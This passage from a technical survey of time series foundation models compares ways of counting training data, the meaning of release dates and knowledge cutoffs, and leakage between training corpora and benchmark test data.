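where the sum covers every ordered pair, including each series paired with itself. If all the series are unrelated, N_eff equals N. If they are all identical, it equals 1, and a corpus with 50 copies each of 100 unrelated series scores 100. For the greenhouse, suppose that each pair of sensors has a correlation of 0.8 or −0.8. The sum is then 3 + 6 × 0.64 = 6.84, and the three variates count as 9 / 6.84, or about 1.3 effective series.

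If the 8,192 climate cells formed blocks of 16, with a correlation of 0.9 between cells in the same block and none between blocks, the same calculation would give an effective number of about 620. Real correlations fade gradually with distance, so this is only an illustration.

Correlation is a flawed measure of similarity for pre-training data because it compares series moment by moment. Two shops with the same Christmas peak in different years could appear unrelated, although a model would learn much the same pattern from both. Correlation is also unreliable for short series. Two unrelated series of 22 random values have an average squared correlation of about 1/21, so a large collection of them would score only about 21 on this formula. That rules out plain correlation for the 10 million insect series. A better measure might compare features such as trend, seasonality and noise, but the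 effective number would then depend on which features the developer chose.

Test results by subject are an indirect check on how varied a corpus is. Moirai 2.0 ranked among the ten best models in most subject areas of GIFT-Eval, but not on nature tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that their corpus may have too little natural and environmental data. Yet about two thirds of its observations are climate data. Both can be true if billions of values from neighbouring grid cells contain few of the patterns found in other natural series, such as river flows. The ranking is only weak evidence for this, since it also depends on how well rival models perform on the same tasks.

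## How much of a corpus a model is trained on

A training run may read only part of a corpus, or it may go through the whole corpus many times. Three quantities need separating:

- data held: everything in the corpus
- data drawn: everything the training program feeds to the model, counting repeats every time
- distinct data drawn: the same total, counting repeats only once

Suppose a program takes five 12-hour windows from the greenhouse day's 24 hourly temperature readings. The data held is 24 values and the data drawn is 60. The distinct data drawn is 24 values if the windows together cover every hour, and fewer if they don't.

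Training proceeds in steps. At each step the program feeds the model a batch of sequences and then adjusts the model's parameters, so

data drawn = steps × batch size × sequence length

This is an upper limit, because padding fills the rest of a sequence when a series is too short. The amount of distinct data also depends on how the program samples values. If it draws n values uniformly at random, with replacement, from a corpus of D values, the expected number of distinct values is about D × (1 − e^(−n/D)). Drawing as many values as the corpus holds would reach about 63% of them, and reaching 95% would take three times as many draws. A program can instead shuffle the corpus and work through it in order, so that no value repeats until all have been used. One complete pass is called an epoch.

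### Chronos drew less than it held

The MOMENT table lists 84 billion observations for Chronos, which is the size of its corpus. Ansari and colleagues trained each Chronos model for 200,000 steps with 256 sequences per step. Each sequence had up to 512 values of history and 64 values to predict, for a maximum of 576 positions.

200,000 × 256 × 576 ≈ 29.5 billion

The program therefore drew at most about a third as much data as the table lists. Nine in ten sequences came from the 10 million blends, and one in ten came from the million synthetic series. A blend combines two recorded series on average, so the 26.5 billion positions from blends were computed from up to 53 billion recorded values. That total includes many repeats, because the program drew each blend between four and five times on average.

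Repeats are easier to estimate for the synthetic series. Liu and colleagues reused these series for Moirai 2.0 and report that they total 1.02 billion observations. Chronos's training drew up to 2.9 billion positions from them, so roughly two thirds of those positions were repeats.

Models also differ in how much they learn from each value they read. The training objective for Chronos scores only the last 64 values of each sequence, for a total of about 3.3 billion predictions over the whole run. Liu and colleagues describe a similar difference between two generations of Moirai. The original scored only the hidden patches, which they take to be 15% of the input. Moirai 2.0 predicts what follows almost every patch, so it gets more training signal from the same amount of data.

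### TimesFM's sampling weights

A sampling weight is the share of training examples that come from one source. TimesFM would have trained almost entirely on hourly and daily page views if Das and colleagues had sampled each source in proportion to its size. Instead, they took 20% of examples from synthetic series and divided the other 80% equally among four groups of real series, grouped by how often each series has a reading.

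They also limited each example to 512 time steps, or 256 for weekly series and 64 for monthly and coarser ones. Their experiments on model size ran for up to 1.5 million steps with 4,096 sequences per step, or about 6.1 billion sequences in all. The last column below is calculated from those settings, assuming every sequence reached its maximum length.

| Source | Time points held | Share of corpus | Sampling weight | Time points drawn, at most |
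|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly and finer | 239.6B | 63% | 20% | 629B |
| Daily | 115.4B | 30% | 20% | 629B |
| Weekly | 16.4B | 4% | 20% | 315B |
| Monthly and coarser | 3.8B | 1% | 20% | 79B |
| Synthetic | 6.1B | 2% | 20% | 629B |

Synthetic series make up about 2% of the time points in the corpus but 20% of the training examples. They could make up 28% of the time points drawn in training, because weekly and monthly examples are shorter. The whole run would draw up to 2.3 trillion time points, six times the size of the corpus. It would go through the hourly data two to three times and the synthetic data about 100 times.

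To test how much the synthetic series contributed, Das and colleagues trained a model with 200 million parameters without them. It did worse on the Monash collection, where many datasets have frequencies that are rare in the corpus, such as quarterly or yearly. On hourly readings from electricity transformers the two models were almost equal, but on 15-minute readings the model trained with synthetic data did considerably better. Synthetic data was only 2% of the corpus but made up a fifth of the training examples, which makes this effect less surprising.

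Developers use various rules to set these weights. In *Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024) started from each source's share of the time points and capped its sampling probability at 5%. Wen and colleagues gave every dataset with at least 100 series the same probability, so a dataset with 200 series supplies as many examples as one with a million. Smaller datasets got a hundredth of that probability.

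Wen and colleagues list roughly 18.5 million series for their main model, of which 14 million, or about three quarters, are generated. But the generated series belong to only two collections, one of synthetic series and one of blends, alongside 132 real datasets. Because datasets are weighted equally, generated series may supply only a few percent of the examples if each collection counts as one dataset. The description of the method suggests that it does, but does not confirm it.

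### Short and long training runs

Much of Moirai 2.0's corpus was probably never used in training. Liu and colleagues trained the model for 100,000 steps with 256 sequences per step, for a total of 25.6 million sequences, fewer than the 36 million series in the corpus. Training could still have included every series if several were packed into one sequence, as with the original Moirai. But using all 295 billion observations once would have required sequences averaging about 11,500 values, and even the longest blends have only 4,096.

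Wen and colleagues also trained for 100,000 steps, but with 2,048 sequences per step and up to 8,192 values per sequence. That is nominally 1.68 trillion positions, or about 105 billion tokens of 16 values each, but much of it is padding. The program takes the longest possible window only a fifth of the time and otherwise picks a random length, so even a very long series fills about 60% of a sequence on average. The training run therefore drew at most about a trillion values.

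### Tokens in language models

The same three quantities apply to language models, whose developers measure text in tokens. A program called a tokenizer divides text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. These may be characters, parts of words or whole words. Three simple tokenizers would give very different counts for the sentence "The greenhouse sensors recorded unusually high humidity."

| Tokenizer | How it divides "unusually" | Tokens in the sentence |
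|---|---|---|
| Whole words and punctuation | unusually | 8 |
| Parts of words | un, usual, ly | 14 |
| Single characters, including spaces | u, n, u, s, u, a, l, l, y | 56 |

Most language models use parts of words as tokens, but their vocabularies differ. A larger vocabulary can hold more long pieces, so the same text usually takes fewer tokens. A tokenizer built mainly from English text tends to break Finnish or Thai into many short pieces, which raises the token count without adding any text.

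A model trained on more tokens can therefore be trained on less text. Suppose one model is trained on 10 trillion tokens that average four characters each, and another on 12 trillion tokens that average three. The first is trained on 40 trillion characters and the second on 36 trillion. Comparing characters or bytes would be fairer, though it would still favour some languages, because writing systems differ in how much they express per character.

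### Repeated, deduplicated and rewritten text

When a developer writes that a model "was trained on 10 trillion tokens", the figure normally counts the tokens drawn from the dataset during training, including repeats, while "a dataset of 10 trillion tokens" normally refers to the size of the dataset itself. The two figures are equal if training makes exactly one pass over the dataset, but developers often repeat text they consider valuable and skip some of the rest.

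Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, reduces the amount of data held. The simplest method computes a short fingerprint of every document and keeps one document for each fingerprint. This misses near-copies, such as a news agency's story under two newspapers' headlines. A program can find those by splitting documents into short runs of words and removing one of any two documents that share most of their runs. The number of "unique tokens" therefore depends on how similar two texts must be to count as copies, and on whether the program compares documents or paragraphs. Deduplication doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of data drawn during training, because the developer can make more passes over what remains.

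Developers may also have a language model rewrite existing text, for example by turning an encyclopedia article into questions and answers. Because the new wording passes a test for duplicates, it adds to the count of unique tokens. Rewriting may help a model learn the same facts in different forms, but it adds few new facts and can introduce errors.

Training often has several stages, such as a long first stage on broad text, a shorter one on selected text, and another on long documents. The total data drawn is the sum over all stages, but the amount of distinct data is usually smaller because later stages may reuse text from the first.

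An invented example shows how much the figures can differ. A developer collects 12 trillion tokens of text and removes duplicates, leaving 8 trillion. A language model rewrites some of this text to produce another trillion. The first stage of training makes one pass over all 9 trillion tokens. The second makes two passes over the best trillion, and the third uses half a trillion tokens of long documents from the same collection.

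| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 12 trillion | Text collected, before deduplication |
| 11.5 trillion | Data drawn over the three stages |
| 9 trillion | Data held for training, all of which the model reads at least once |
| 8 trillion | Distinct text without the rewritten part |

The developer could accurately describe any of the four figures as the size of the training data. If a table used the 12 trillion figure for this model and the equivalent of the 8 trillion figure for a rival, it would show this model with 50% more data even if the two had identical data.

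### Does a larger corpus give better forecasts?

The relation between size and accuracy is clearest when the mix of data stays the same. Yao and colleagues selected about 17 billion time points from LOTSA, the corpus of the original Moirai, and made subsets of 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion time points with similar variety. Errors fell roughly along a power law:

error ≈ (D_c / D)^α

Here D is the number of time points, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the results. On such a curve, every tenfold increase in data reduces the error by the same percentage, which would be 11% if α were 0.05. The pattern held both for unused data from the training datasets and for datasets that the models had never seen.

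This mainly tested the effect of distinct data. Yao and colleagues describe a single training schedule of 100,000 steps with 128 sequences per step, or 12.8 million sequences. The smallest subset had fewer time points than that, so training must have repeated the same data constantly. A similar number of draws from the full corpus would reach far more distinct values. The team also removed noisy series, and the largest corpus it tested was smaller than most of those in the MOMENT table. The result is good evidence that adding clean, varied data helps at that scale, but not much evidence about the effect of going from 100 billion to 300 billion.

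In another experiment, Wen and colleagues changed the data mix but drew the same nominal amount. The errors below are on GIFT-Eval, relative to a simple seasonal forecast.

| Training data | Error |
|---|---|
| Synthetic series only | 0.832 |
| Real series only | 0.790 |
| Real series, synthetic series and 4 million blends | 0.712 |
| The same with 10 million blends, some from test datasets | 0.696 |

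Adding generated series to the real ones reduced the error by about 10%, although the model was trained on no more data in total. The last row is not a fair zero-shot result. On TIME, a benchmark that neither corpus overlaps, the broader set of blends lowered the error by only 1.4%.

Drawing more training examples from the same corpus also appeared to help. The error of the team's models fell steadily between 20,000 and 100,000 steps, while the corpus stayed the same. Part of this improvement may come from the training schedule, which makes smaller adjustments to the parameters towards the end of a run.

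*Corpus Composition Matters*, a study at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers 11 programs that generate synthetic series, with 11.2 billion time points between them. The researchers trained small versions of Chronos and Moirai from scratch on the output of single generators, on an equal mixture of all 11, on real data, and on combinations of real and synthetic data in which real data supplied 75%, 50% or 25% of the training windows. These percentages are sampling weights, so they describe the data used in training, not the sizes of the collections.

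Models trained on data from a single generator did poorly outside a narrow range of conditions, and the mixture of generators worked better for purely synthetic training. Adding real data improved both models further. Combining real and synthetic data beat real data alone for Moirai but only came close to it for Chronos. The best mix therefore depends partly on the model. A column with one total for real and synthetic data would hide the mix, which affected performance in this study.

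Some synthetic data supplies examples that recorded collections lack. For *Chronos-2*, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that could use related series, such as promotions when forecasting sales. Good training data of this kind is scarce, so they generated univariate series and imposed relationships on them. Those relationships make the data valuable, but a count of observations does not capture them.

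### Moirai 2.0 and its larger relatives

Moirai 2.0 is about 30 times smaller than the largest version of the original Moirai, yet it is more accurate on GIFT-Eval. Liu and colleagues trained it on more data, but they also changed its architecture, training objective and method of producing forecasts. They made the changes one at a time, so the improvement can be roughly divided among them. The first error measure below applies to a single best forecast, and the second applies to the whole range of likely outcomes that the model predicts.

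| Change | Error of single forecast | Error of predicted range |
|---|---|---|
| New corpus | 0.929 to 0.85 | 0.647 to 0.58 |
| New training objective | 0.85 to 0.744 | 0.58 to 0.553 |

The new corpus clearly accounted for only part of the improvement. The new objective improved the single forecast more than the corpus did, while the corpus had the larger effect on the predicted range. The order of the changes may have affected both results, since the benefit of a new corpus could depend on the objective.

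Liu and colleagues also trained larger versions of Moirai 2.0 on the same corpus, but these versions did slightly worse. The error rose from 0.728 with 11 million parameters to 0.732 with 87 million and 0.743 with 305 million. They suggest that the smallest model already makes full use of the available data, and that larger ones would need a bigger and more varied corpus.

The length of the training run is another possible explanation. Moirai 2.0 drew only 25.6 million sequences and probably never read much of its corpus. Wen and colleagues drew eight times as many, and their larger models were consistently more accurate. The two studies differ in many other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Training the largest Moirai 2.0 for longer on the same corpus would test this directly. If accuracy improved, the model would have been limited by how much data it drew rather than by the size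 of its corpus.

### More data in finance

In the finance study, Rahimikia and colleagues began with 131 million daily returns on US stocks and added returns from other countries to reach 445 million. They then added 1.26 billion monthly values describing the companies, for a total of 1.70 billion. About three quarters of the largest corpus is therefore a different kind of data from the daily returns that the models had to predict.

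The effect depended on the type of model. With the global returns, the Sharpe ratio of CatBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, fell from 6.39 to about 4.67 for US stocks, with 512 days of history as input and before trading costs. The small version of Chronos improved from 5.42 to about 6.04. The researchers did not tune CatBoost's settings for the larger dataset, which may explain some of its decline.

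Rahimikia and colleagues matched the synthetic series to the company data in number, length and pattern of missing values. The comparable gains from the synthetic series are therefore some of the best evidence that quantity and variety can help even when the added series are unrelated to the subject. However, the models were small, with at most 46 million parameters, and the corpus was far smaller than those of the general forecasters.

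### What a size column can explain

The size of a corpus limits how many distinct recorded values a model can learn from. The MOMENT table lists 0.36 billion observations for Lag-Llama, so further training on that corpus could not expose the model to a billion different ones. When two corpora differ this much in size, the difference is a reasonable first explanation for a gap in accuracy between the models trained on them, particularly if the corpora have similar subjects and frequencies.

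Smaller differences in corpus size explain much less, because the sizes may not reflect the data the models were trained on. For example, Ansari and colleagues report that the smallest Chronos model, with 20 million parameters, beat the largest original Moirai, with 311 million, on 15 datasets that were also in Chronos's training data. They point out that Moirai had a significantly larger corpus. That corpus, LOTSA, is larger than Chronos's if measured by its 231 billion values, but smaller if measured by its 27.6 billion time steps. Neither number shows how much data was drawn during training, and Chronos also had the advantage of training on earlier parts of the test series.

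How much more data TimesFM was trained on than Chronos depends on what is counted. TimesFM's corpus is about 4.5 times as large as the recorded data used to train Chronos. If both runs filled their sequences, TimesFM processed about 77 times as many values during training, but only about 2.4 times as many tokens, because each TimesFM token covers 32 values.

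## What release dates and data cutoffs tell a reader

The last data row in the MOMENT table is labeled "public release", which could refer to several events whose dates have different uses. In the list below, weights are a model's trained parameters, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of them.

| Date | Main use |
|---|---|
| First preprint | Deciding who proposed a method first |
| Release of the weights | Deciding which rivals a later paper could have tested |
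| Release of the corpus | Finding out when other people could first search it or train on it |
| Release of a revised checkpoint | Identifying the version that a test used |
| Data cutoff, the date of the latest data in the corpus | Showing that test data is newer than the training data |

Only the cutoff describes the data directly, but the release date of a model's weights limits how recent the data can be. A model whose weights were released in May cannot have learned from readings taken in June. A preprint's date sets no such limit, because researchers may retrain the model afterwards. The first preprint on TimesFM dates from October 2023, but Das and colleagues' 2024 version describes a corpus that includes page views up to November 2023.

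### "Public release" in the MOMENT table

The row is directly below the one on whether the data is public, so readers would probably take its entries as the dates when each corpus became available. The entries cannot all be preprint dates, because Lag-Llama's is February 2024 although its first preprint appeared in October 2023, and TimesFM and TimeGPT-1 have dashes although both had preprints that same month. The entries could be release dates for either weights or corpora. The dashes fit either reading, because the table lists TimesFM and TimeGPT-1 as neither open source nor trained on public data.

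Whether the dash for TimesFM was correct depends on which reading is right. Google uploaded the first checkpoint to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, on 3 May 2024, according to the commit history (the dated record of changes) of its *timesfm-1.0-200m* (2024). Google Research's *TimesFM*, the model card published with the weights as documentation, calls it the first open checkpoint. Goswami and colleagues revised the table five months later but left the dash. If the row gives release dates for weights, the dash was out of date and should have been replaced with May 2024, the same month as MOMENT's own. If the row is about corpora, the dash was correct, since Google had not released the corpus. Either way, the separate entry listing TimesFM as not open source was out of date.

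Whether a model was first can depend on which kind of date is compared. The MOMENT paper calls its models the first open-source family of time series foundation models, but its table lists earlier release dates for five other models. Two of these, Moirai and Chronos, were also families, with models in several sizes. The claim might hold for another kind of date, but a reader would need that date for every model to check it.

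### TimesFM-3 and its separate cutoffs

Google released TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) reports a corpus of more than 1 trillion time points. The model card, Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, lists four sources and gives cutoffs for two.

| Source | Cutoff | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| Google Trends | End of 2022 | 44 months |
| Wikipedia and related page views | November 2023 | 33 months |
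| GIFT-Eval pre-training collection, minus datasets that overlap a benchmark called fev-bench | Not given | – |
| Synthetic and augmented series | Not given | – |

Someone who treated the release date as the cutoff would needlessly reject almost three years of page views as test data. Using a separate cutoff for each source is also risky. Searches from 2023 are newer than any Google Trends data in the corpus, but a news event that year would have raised both searches and page views, and the corpus includes those page views. A cautious test would therefore use only data from after the latest cutoff of any source.

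Dating the training data is difficult when two cutoffs are missing. The GIFT-Eval collection is a subset of LOTSA, which Woo and colleagues described in early 2024, so its records should end by then unless somebody has extended them. Random synthetic curves have no meaningful date. Augmented series are as recent as the recordings used to make them, but the card does not specify those recordings.

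A newer model does not necessarily have newer data. Google Research gives the same two cutoffs for TimesFM-2.5, released in September 2025, and the page-view cutoff has not changed since the original TimesFM.

Published cutoffs are still useful for choosing test data. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) tested TimesFM-3 on 101 macroeconomic series observed after the model's documented training data ends, and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between it and classical methods. The paper's main experiment did not need a cutoff because it used 7,200 new series generated from nine known processes. No model could have trained on those exact series, although TimesFM-3 may have trained on similar synthetic ones.

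### Stated and effective cutoffs in language models

Developers of language models often state a knowledge cutoff, but the dates are not always consistent or comparable. A table in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) gives March 2023 for the smaller Llama 3 model and December 2023 for the larger one, and lists the Qwen3 cutoffs as undisclosed. It gives June 2024 for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, while *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) gives July 2024. Anthropic gives two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5, February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for the full training data.

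Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the effective cutoff, which they define for one source at a time. It is the date of the version of that source that the model matches most closely. To find it, they collected versions of the same material from 2016 to 2023 and measured the model's perplexity on each. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p_i)

where p_i is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. A lower perplexity means that the text was less surprising to the model. The month with the lowest perplexity, relative to other months, gives the effective cutoff.

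The effective cutoff can be earlier than the stated one even if the developer's statement is correct. A corpus may include a 2023 copy of Wikipedia along with scraped web pages that contain older versions of the same articles. If the older versions are common enough, the model will match them more closely than the 2023 copy.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) uses this method for 13 models. It also describes a test of small open models on 18 facts that change regularly, with three wordings of each question. The answers did not clearly favor a single year, so an effective cutoff is better understood as a summary of mixed knowledge than as a sharp limit.

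Measuring perplexity requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies do not provide. Pęzik and colleagues instead wrote 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. They put the graded answers in date order and used an algorithm to find points where the average score changed abruptly.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Cutoff the model gave when asked | Detected changes |
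|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 |

Asking the model for its cutoff date was unreliable. The answer was earlier than the developer's date in all five cases, by almost three years for gpt-oss-120b. Refusals make the detected dates less certain, because developers may train a model to decline questions about recent events that appear in its training data.

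At least 13 of the models Pęzik and colleagues studied, from nine developers, have a change in February 2023. Harder questions after that date, or a change in how much news text was available to all the developers, would explain this pattern better than stages of training. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that two changes in one model may correspond to different stages, but so many companies are unlikely to have ended a stage in the same month.

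The newest measurements come from *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which has 200 multiple-choice questions on financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Li, Wan and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's accuracy by month, with a high level, a straight decline and a low level. They define the model's knowledge boundary as the first month at the low level.

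| Model | Released | Stated cutoff | Measured boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | September 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | July 2026 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | October 2026 | None | June 2026 |

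GPT-5.6-Sol's training data appears to include facts from several months after its stated cutoff, perhaps because later stages of training used newer data. The size of the gap is uncertain. When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on resampled questions, the middle 90% of estimated cutoffs fell between March and June.

Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, has training data that runs to July 2025, but its knowledge cutoff as measured by testing matches the earlier date given for its reliable knowledge. The model may have learned little from the final months of data because people had not yet written much about recent events. The evidence for the measured cutoff is also weak, since accuracy fell only from 37% for January 2025 to 27% for February, and guessing would score 25%.

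### Tests that use only later data

A cutoff lets testers exclude old data by date, without searching the corpus. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark called TimesX in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, and recommend testing each model only on tasks from after its knowledge cutoff. TimesX covers 190 quantities, such as search interest, commodity prices and exchange rates, along with related news and other text. A largely automated process adds new data, so the benchmark can remain usable as newer models come with later cutoffs.

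*LiveHouse-TS*, by Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), collects forecasts before the outcomes exist. It draws on 17 continuously updated datasets, including river flows, bicycle hire and earthquake counts. A check called the future-only gate removes any task dated before a model joined the benchmark. The method needs no information about the training data, so it also works for models with undisclosed corpora. The paper classes TS-Arena as a live benchmark too, with three datasets from one subject area.

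Live tests are slow for infrequent data, since a forecast of next year's economic output takes at least a year to score. Models that join at different times may also be scored on periods that are harder or easier to forecast. The LiveHouse-TS rankings differ from those on older benchmarks. Leakage (the presence of test data, or closely related data, in training) could explain this, but so could the differences in subjects and periods.

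For their finance study, Rahimikia and colleagues needed results for many past years. A model released in 2024 and used to forecast returns for 2010 could already have learned from later prices. They therefore trained new models from scratch for every year, using only financial data up to that year's cutoff. This keeps later data out while preserving a long test period, but it multiplies the number of training runs, which was feasible partly because the models were small.

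The date of an observation can differ from the date it became public. September's economic figures usually appear in October, and statistical agencies may revise them later. Li and colleagues dated each fact by when it became public and used archived versions of US economic data to avoid later revisions.

Some benchmarks lower the risk of leakage by using unfamiliar data instead of recent data. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) assembled the 50 datasets of TIME from sources that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. A developer could still have collected the same public records for training, so a dataset recorded after the model's data cutoff gives stronger assurance.

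### Why a before-and-after gap does not measure leakage

Comparing a model's accuracy on data from before and after its release can give a wrong estimate of leakage, as Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) show in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* They tested Chronos on daily rainfall from US gauges that were not in its corpus, using 300 test windows from 2010 to 2014 and 1,055 that began in June 2024 or later, after Amazon had built the models.

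The error measure was cross-entropy, which is higher when a model gives less probability to the values that actually occurred. The 46-million-parameter version of Chronos averaged about 135 nats (the unit of this measure) on the older windows and 10.2 nats less on the newer ones. Chronos had trained on neither set, so it could not have memorised either. Its corpus did include related weather data from the earlier years, but that should have made the older windows easier to predict.

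The 10.2 nats were about twice the difference Yang and colleagues wanted to study, between gauges inside and outside the corpus over the same years. A simple rainfall statistic, calculated without a forecasting model, could also distinguish the two periods. Given one random window from each period, it ranked them in a consistent order 60.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This only just exceeded the team's preset limit of 60%, so the 10.2 nats are the stronger evidence. The team instead compared gauges over the same years, which gave an upper limit of about 5% on the advantage from being in the corpus.

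*FinCutBench* provides a second example, with a control. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Sol to recall companies' quarterly earnings and, separately, to forecast them from information available before the quarter began. They put the same questions to Qwen2.5-72B, an older model, and calculated

net change = (after − before) for the tested model − (after − before) for the control

The share of earnings that GPT-5.6-Sol recalled fell from 87% before its boundary to 31% afterwards. The control model's score fell by only 9 percentage points, so the net drop was 47 points. GPT-5.6-Sol's forecasting error more than doubled, but this isn't strong evidence of leakage because the control's error rose slightly more. The later quarters were evidently harder for both models to forecast.

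A similar comparison on TimesX points more clearly to leakage. Liu, Zhou and colleagues split 120 search-interest series at June 2024, the knowledge cutoff they use for both language models below.

| Model | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash (language model) | 0.514 | 0.594 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (language model) | 0.606 | 0.681 |
| TimesFM-2.5 (time series model) | 0.563 | 0.573 |
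| Moirai 2.0 (time series model) | 0.691 | 0.696 |

The language models' errors rose by 12% to 16% in the later period, and those of the time series models by less than 2%. The time series models serve as controls because, according to the descriptions of their training data, they had seen neither period. The later period could still have been harder for language models in particular, and an older language model would have been a closer control.

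Evaluators can still rank models using only later data, because an easy period is easy for all the models if they forecast the same new series.

### Checkpoints that change under the same name

Pęzik and colleagues point out that a release date puts a firm limit on how recent the training data can be only for models with downloadable weights. When a company runs the model on its own servers, it can replace the weights without changing the name. Suppose it releases a forecasting model in January and replaces it in June with a version trained on data up to May. Someone who tests the service in July on readings from March would wrongly conclude from the January date that the model could not have been trained on them.

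A live benchmark would avoid that error, because nobody can train a model on outcomes that haven't happened yet. But its average score would combine the results of two models.

A model name can cover several versions, even when developers announce every update. TS-Arena lists the exact checkpoints it runs but describes each model family only once. Its entry for Moirai lists LOTSA as the training data, although one of the four versions it covers, Moirai 2.0, was trained on a different corpus. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 includes the date of its October update in its name. The date identifies the version but not its training data, for which no overall cutoff is available.

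For downloadable models, a commit identifier solves part of the problem. Google's page for *timesfm-1.0-200m*, the first TimesFM, shows 11 commits within months of the repository's release. The documentation had changed since the initial upload, but the folder containing the weights had not. A "last updated" date alone would not show whether the weights or only the documentation had changed. Ebrahim and colleagues recorded the revision of TimesFM-3 they tested and the date they accessed it, 23 September 2026, so other researchers can obtain the same weights even if Google later changes the files.

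## Overlap between training data and test data

Including a whole benchmark in a corpus can leave the corpus's rounded total unchanged. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of its test datasets as 177 million data points. Its breakdown by number of variates implies that this figure counts values; the size in time steps is 158 million. Adding all of these values to LOTSA, Moirai's corpus, would increase its value count by less than 0.1%, and the rounded figure would still be 231 billion.

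Besides the names of the training datasets, readers often need to know the version of the model and which split of each dataset it was trained on. According to Wen and colleagues, the developers of TiRex released version 1.1 partly to address leakage in the original, so a score labelled only "TiRex" could come from either version. Splits matter because the same dataset can be used for both training and testing. Aksu and colleagues reserve the last 10% of each GIFT-Eval dataset for testing and offer the rest for training, and the developers of Moirai 2.0 used that training portion. A reader who saw only the dataset names might conclude that the model had seen the test values, when it had seen only the earlier part of each series. Training on the earlier part of a series is normal for a conventional forecasting model, but the resulting score is not zero-shot.

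Zhang and colleagues write in *Time Series as Language* that they "strictly filtered out" benchmark datasets from their corpus, but their main text does not name the datasets they removed or explain how they recognised copies, which makes the claim harder to check.

### Direct and indirect leakage

Meyer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage. In direct leakage, the training corpus included the test series. In indirect leakage, the corpus included a closely related series from the same period, but not the test series itself.

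Suppose a test requires a model to forecast the temperature in a greenhouse on a particular day in June. If the training data contains that day's readings, the leakage is direct. If it contains only a neighbour's greenhouse readings for that day, the leakage is indirect, because the model may have learned that a heatwave arrived in the afternoon. The neighbour's readings from the previous week would be harmless, since a real forecaster could have had them.

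Meyer and colleagues give a possible example from Melbourne. One public dataset contains the city's weather from January 2010 to May 2021, and another contains pedestrian counts with a test period at the end of April 2020. Moirai, Time-MoE, Sundial and Toto all used both datasets. If rain keeps people indoors, training on the weather of those days could help a model predict the number of pedestrians. Nobody has shown that this affected these models' scores.

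Forecasters usually prevent leakage by splitting each series at a date and testing on what follows. Indirect leakage can still occur if the dates differ between series. Meyer and colleagues therefore want all test data to be later than the latest training data of any model in the comparison, as in the live benchmarks described above.

### Which datasets nobody has trained on

Meyer and colleagues traced 401 datasets through the papers on 22 time series foundation models to find out how developers divide public data between training and testing. For each model, they recorded whether a dataset was used only for pre-training, used only for zero-shot testing, or split by date and used for both fine-tuning and testing.

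Every team had chosen a different combination of datasets, and no dataset served as a zero-shot test for every team. Only 6% of the datasets, or about 24, had never been in any model's pre-training or fine-tuning data. For example, many researchers use the electricity transformer readings in the Informer collection as a zero-shot test, but Lag-Llama was pre-trained on some of these series.

The 6% applies to a comparison of all 22 models at once. Two models can be compared on any dataset that neither trained on, which usually leaves more datasets to choose from. The pool of datasets for a full comparison can only shrink as developers release more models, unless someone adds new datasets.

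Evaluators have already made the mistake of testing foundation models on data used to train them. Meyer and colleagues found a peer-reviewed study that did this with a dataset called Electricity, which all of the foundation models it tested had been pre-trained on. In another study, Chronos had an error of 4.9 on Spanish energy data, against 8.1 for the best conventional model. The foundation models had been pre-trained on that dataset too, so it is unclear how much of the lead came from better forecasting.

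### Renamed and resampled datasets

Readers can miss overlap even in a complete list of training datasets, because one dataset may have several names. ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014 appears as "Electricity" in the Monash repository and as "ECL" in the Informer collection. Someone who searched the list for "ECL" could miss the dataset if it appeared under either of its other names.

Comparing the values themselves would solve that problem but could still miss some overlap. The Monash dataset Elecdemand is part of the Australian Electricity Demand dataset with the values scaled by a factor of 1,000, so an exact comparison would find no match. Datasets can also appear to overlap when they don't. Monash and another collection, GluonTS, both have a dataset of car rides from 2015 and cite the same source for it, but Meyer and colleagues found that one contains data on Lyft and the other on Uber.

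The most tangled example is a dataset of US solar power.

| Version | Area | Interval between readings | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos corpus | All US states | 5 minutes, 1 hour | Pre-training of Chronos |
| Monash repository | Alabama | 10 minutes, 1 week | Pre-training of Lag-Llama and TinyTimeMixers |
| GIFT-Eval | Alabama | 10 minutes, 1 hour, 1 day, 1 week | Testing |

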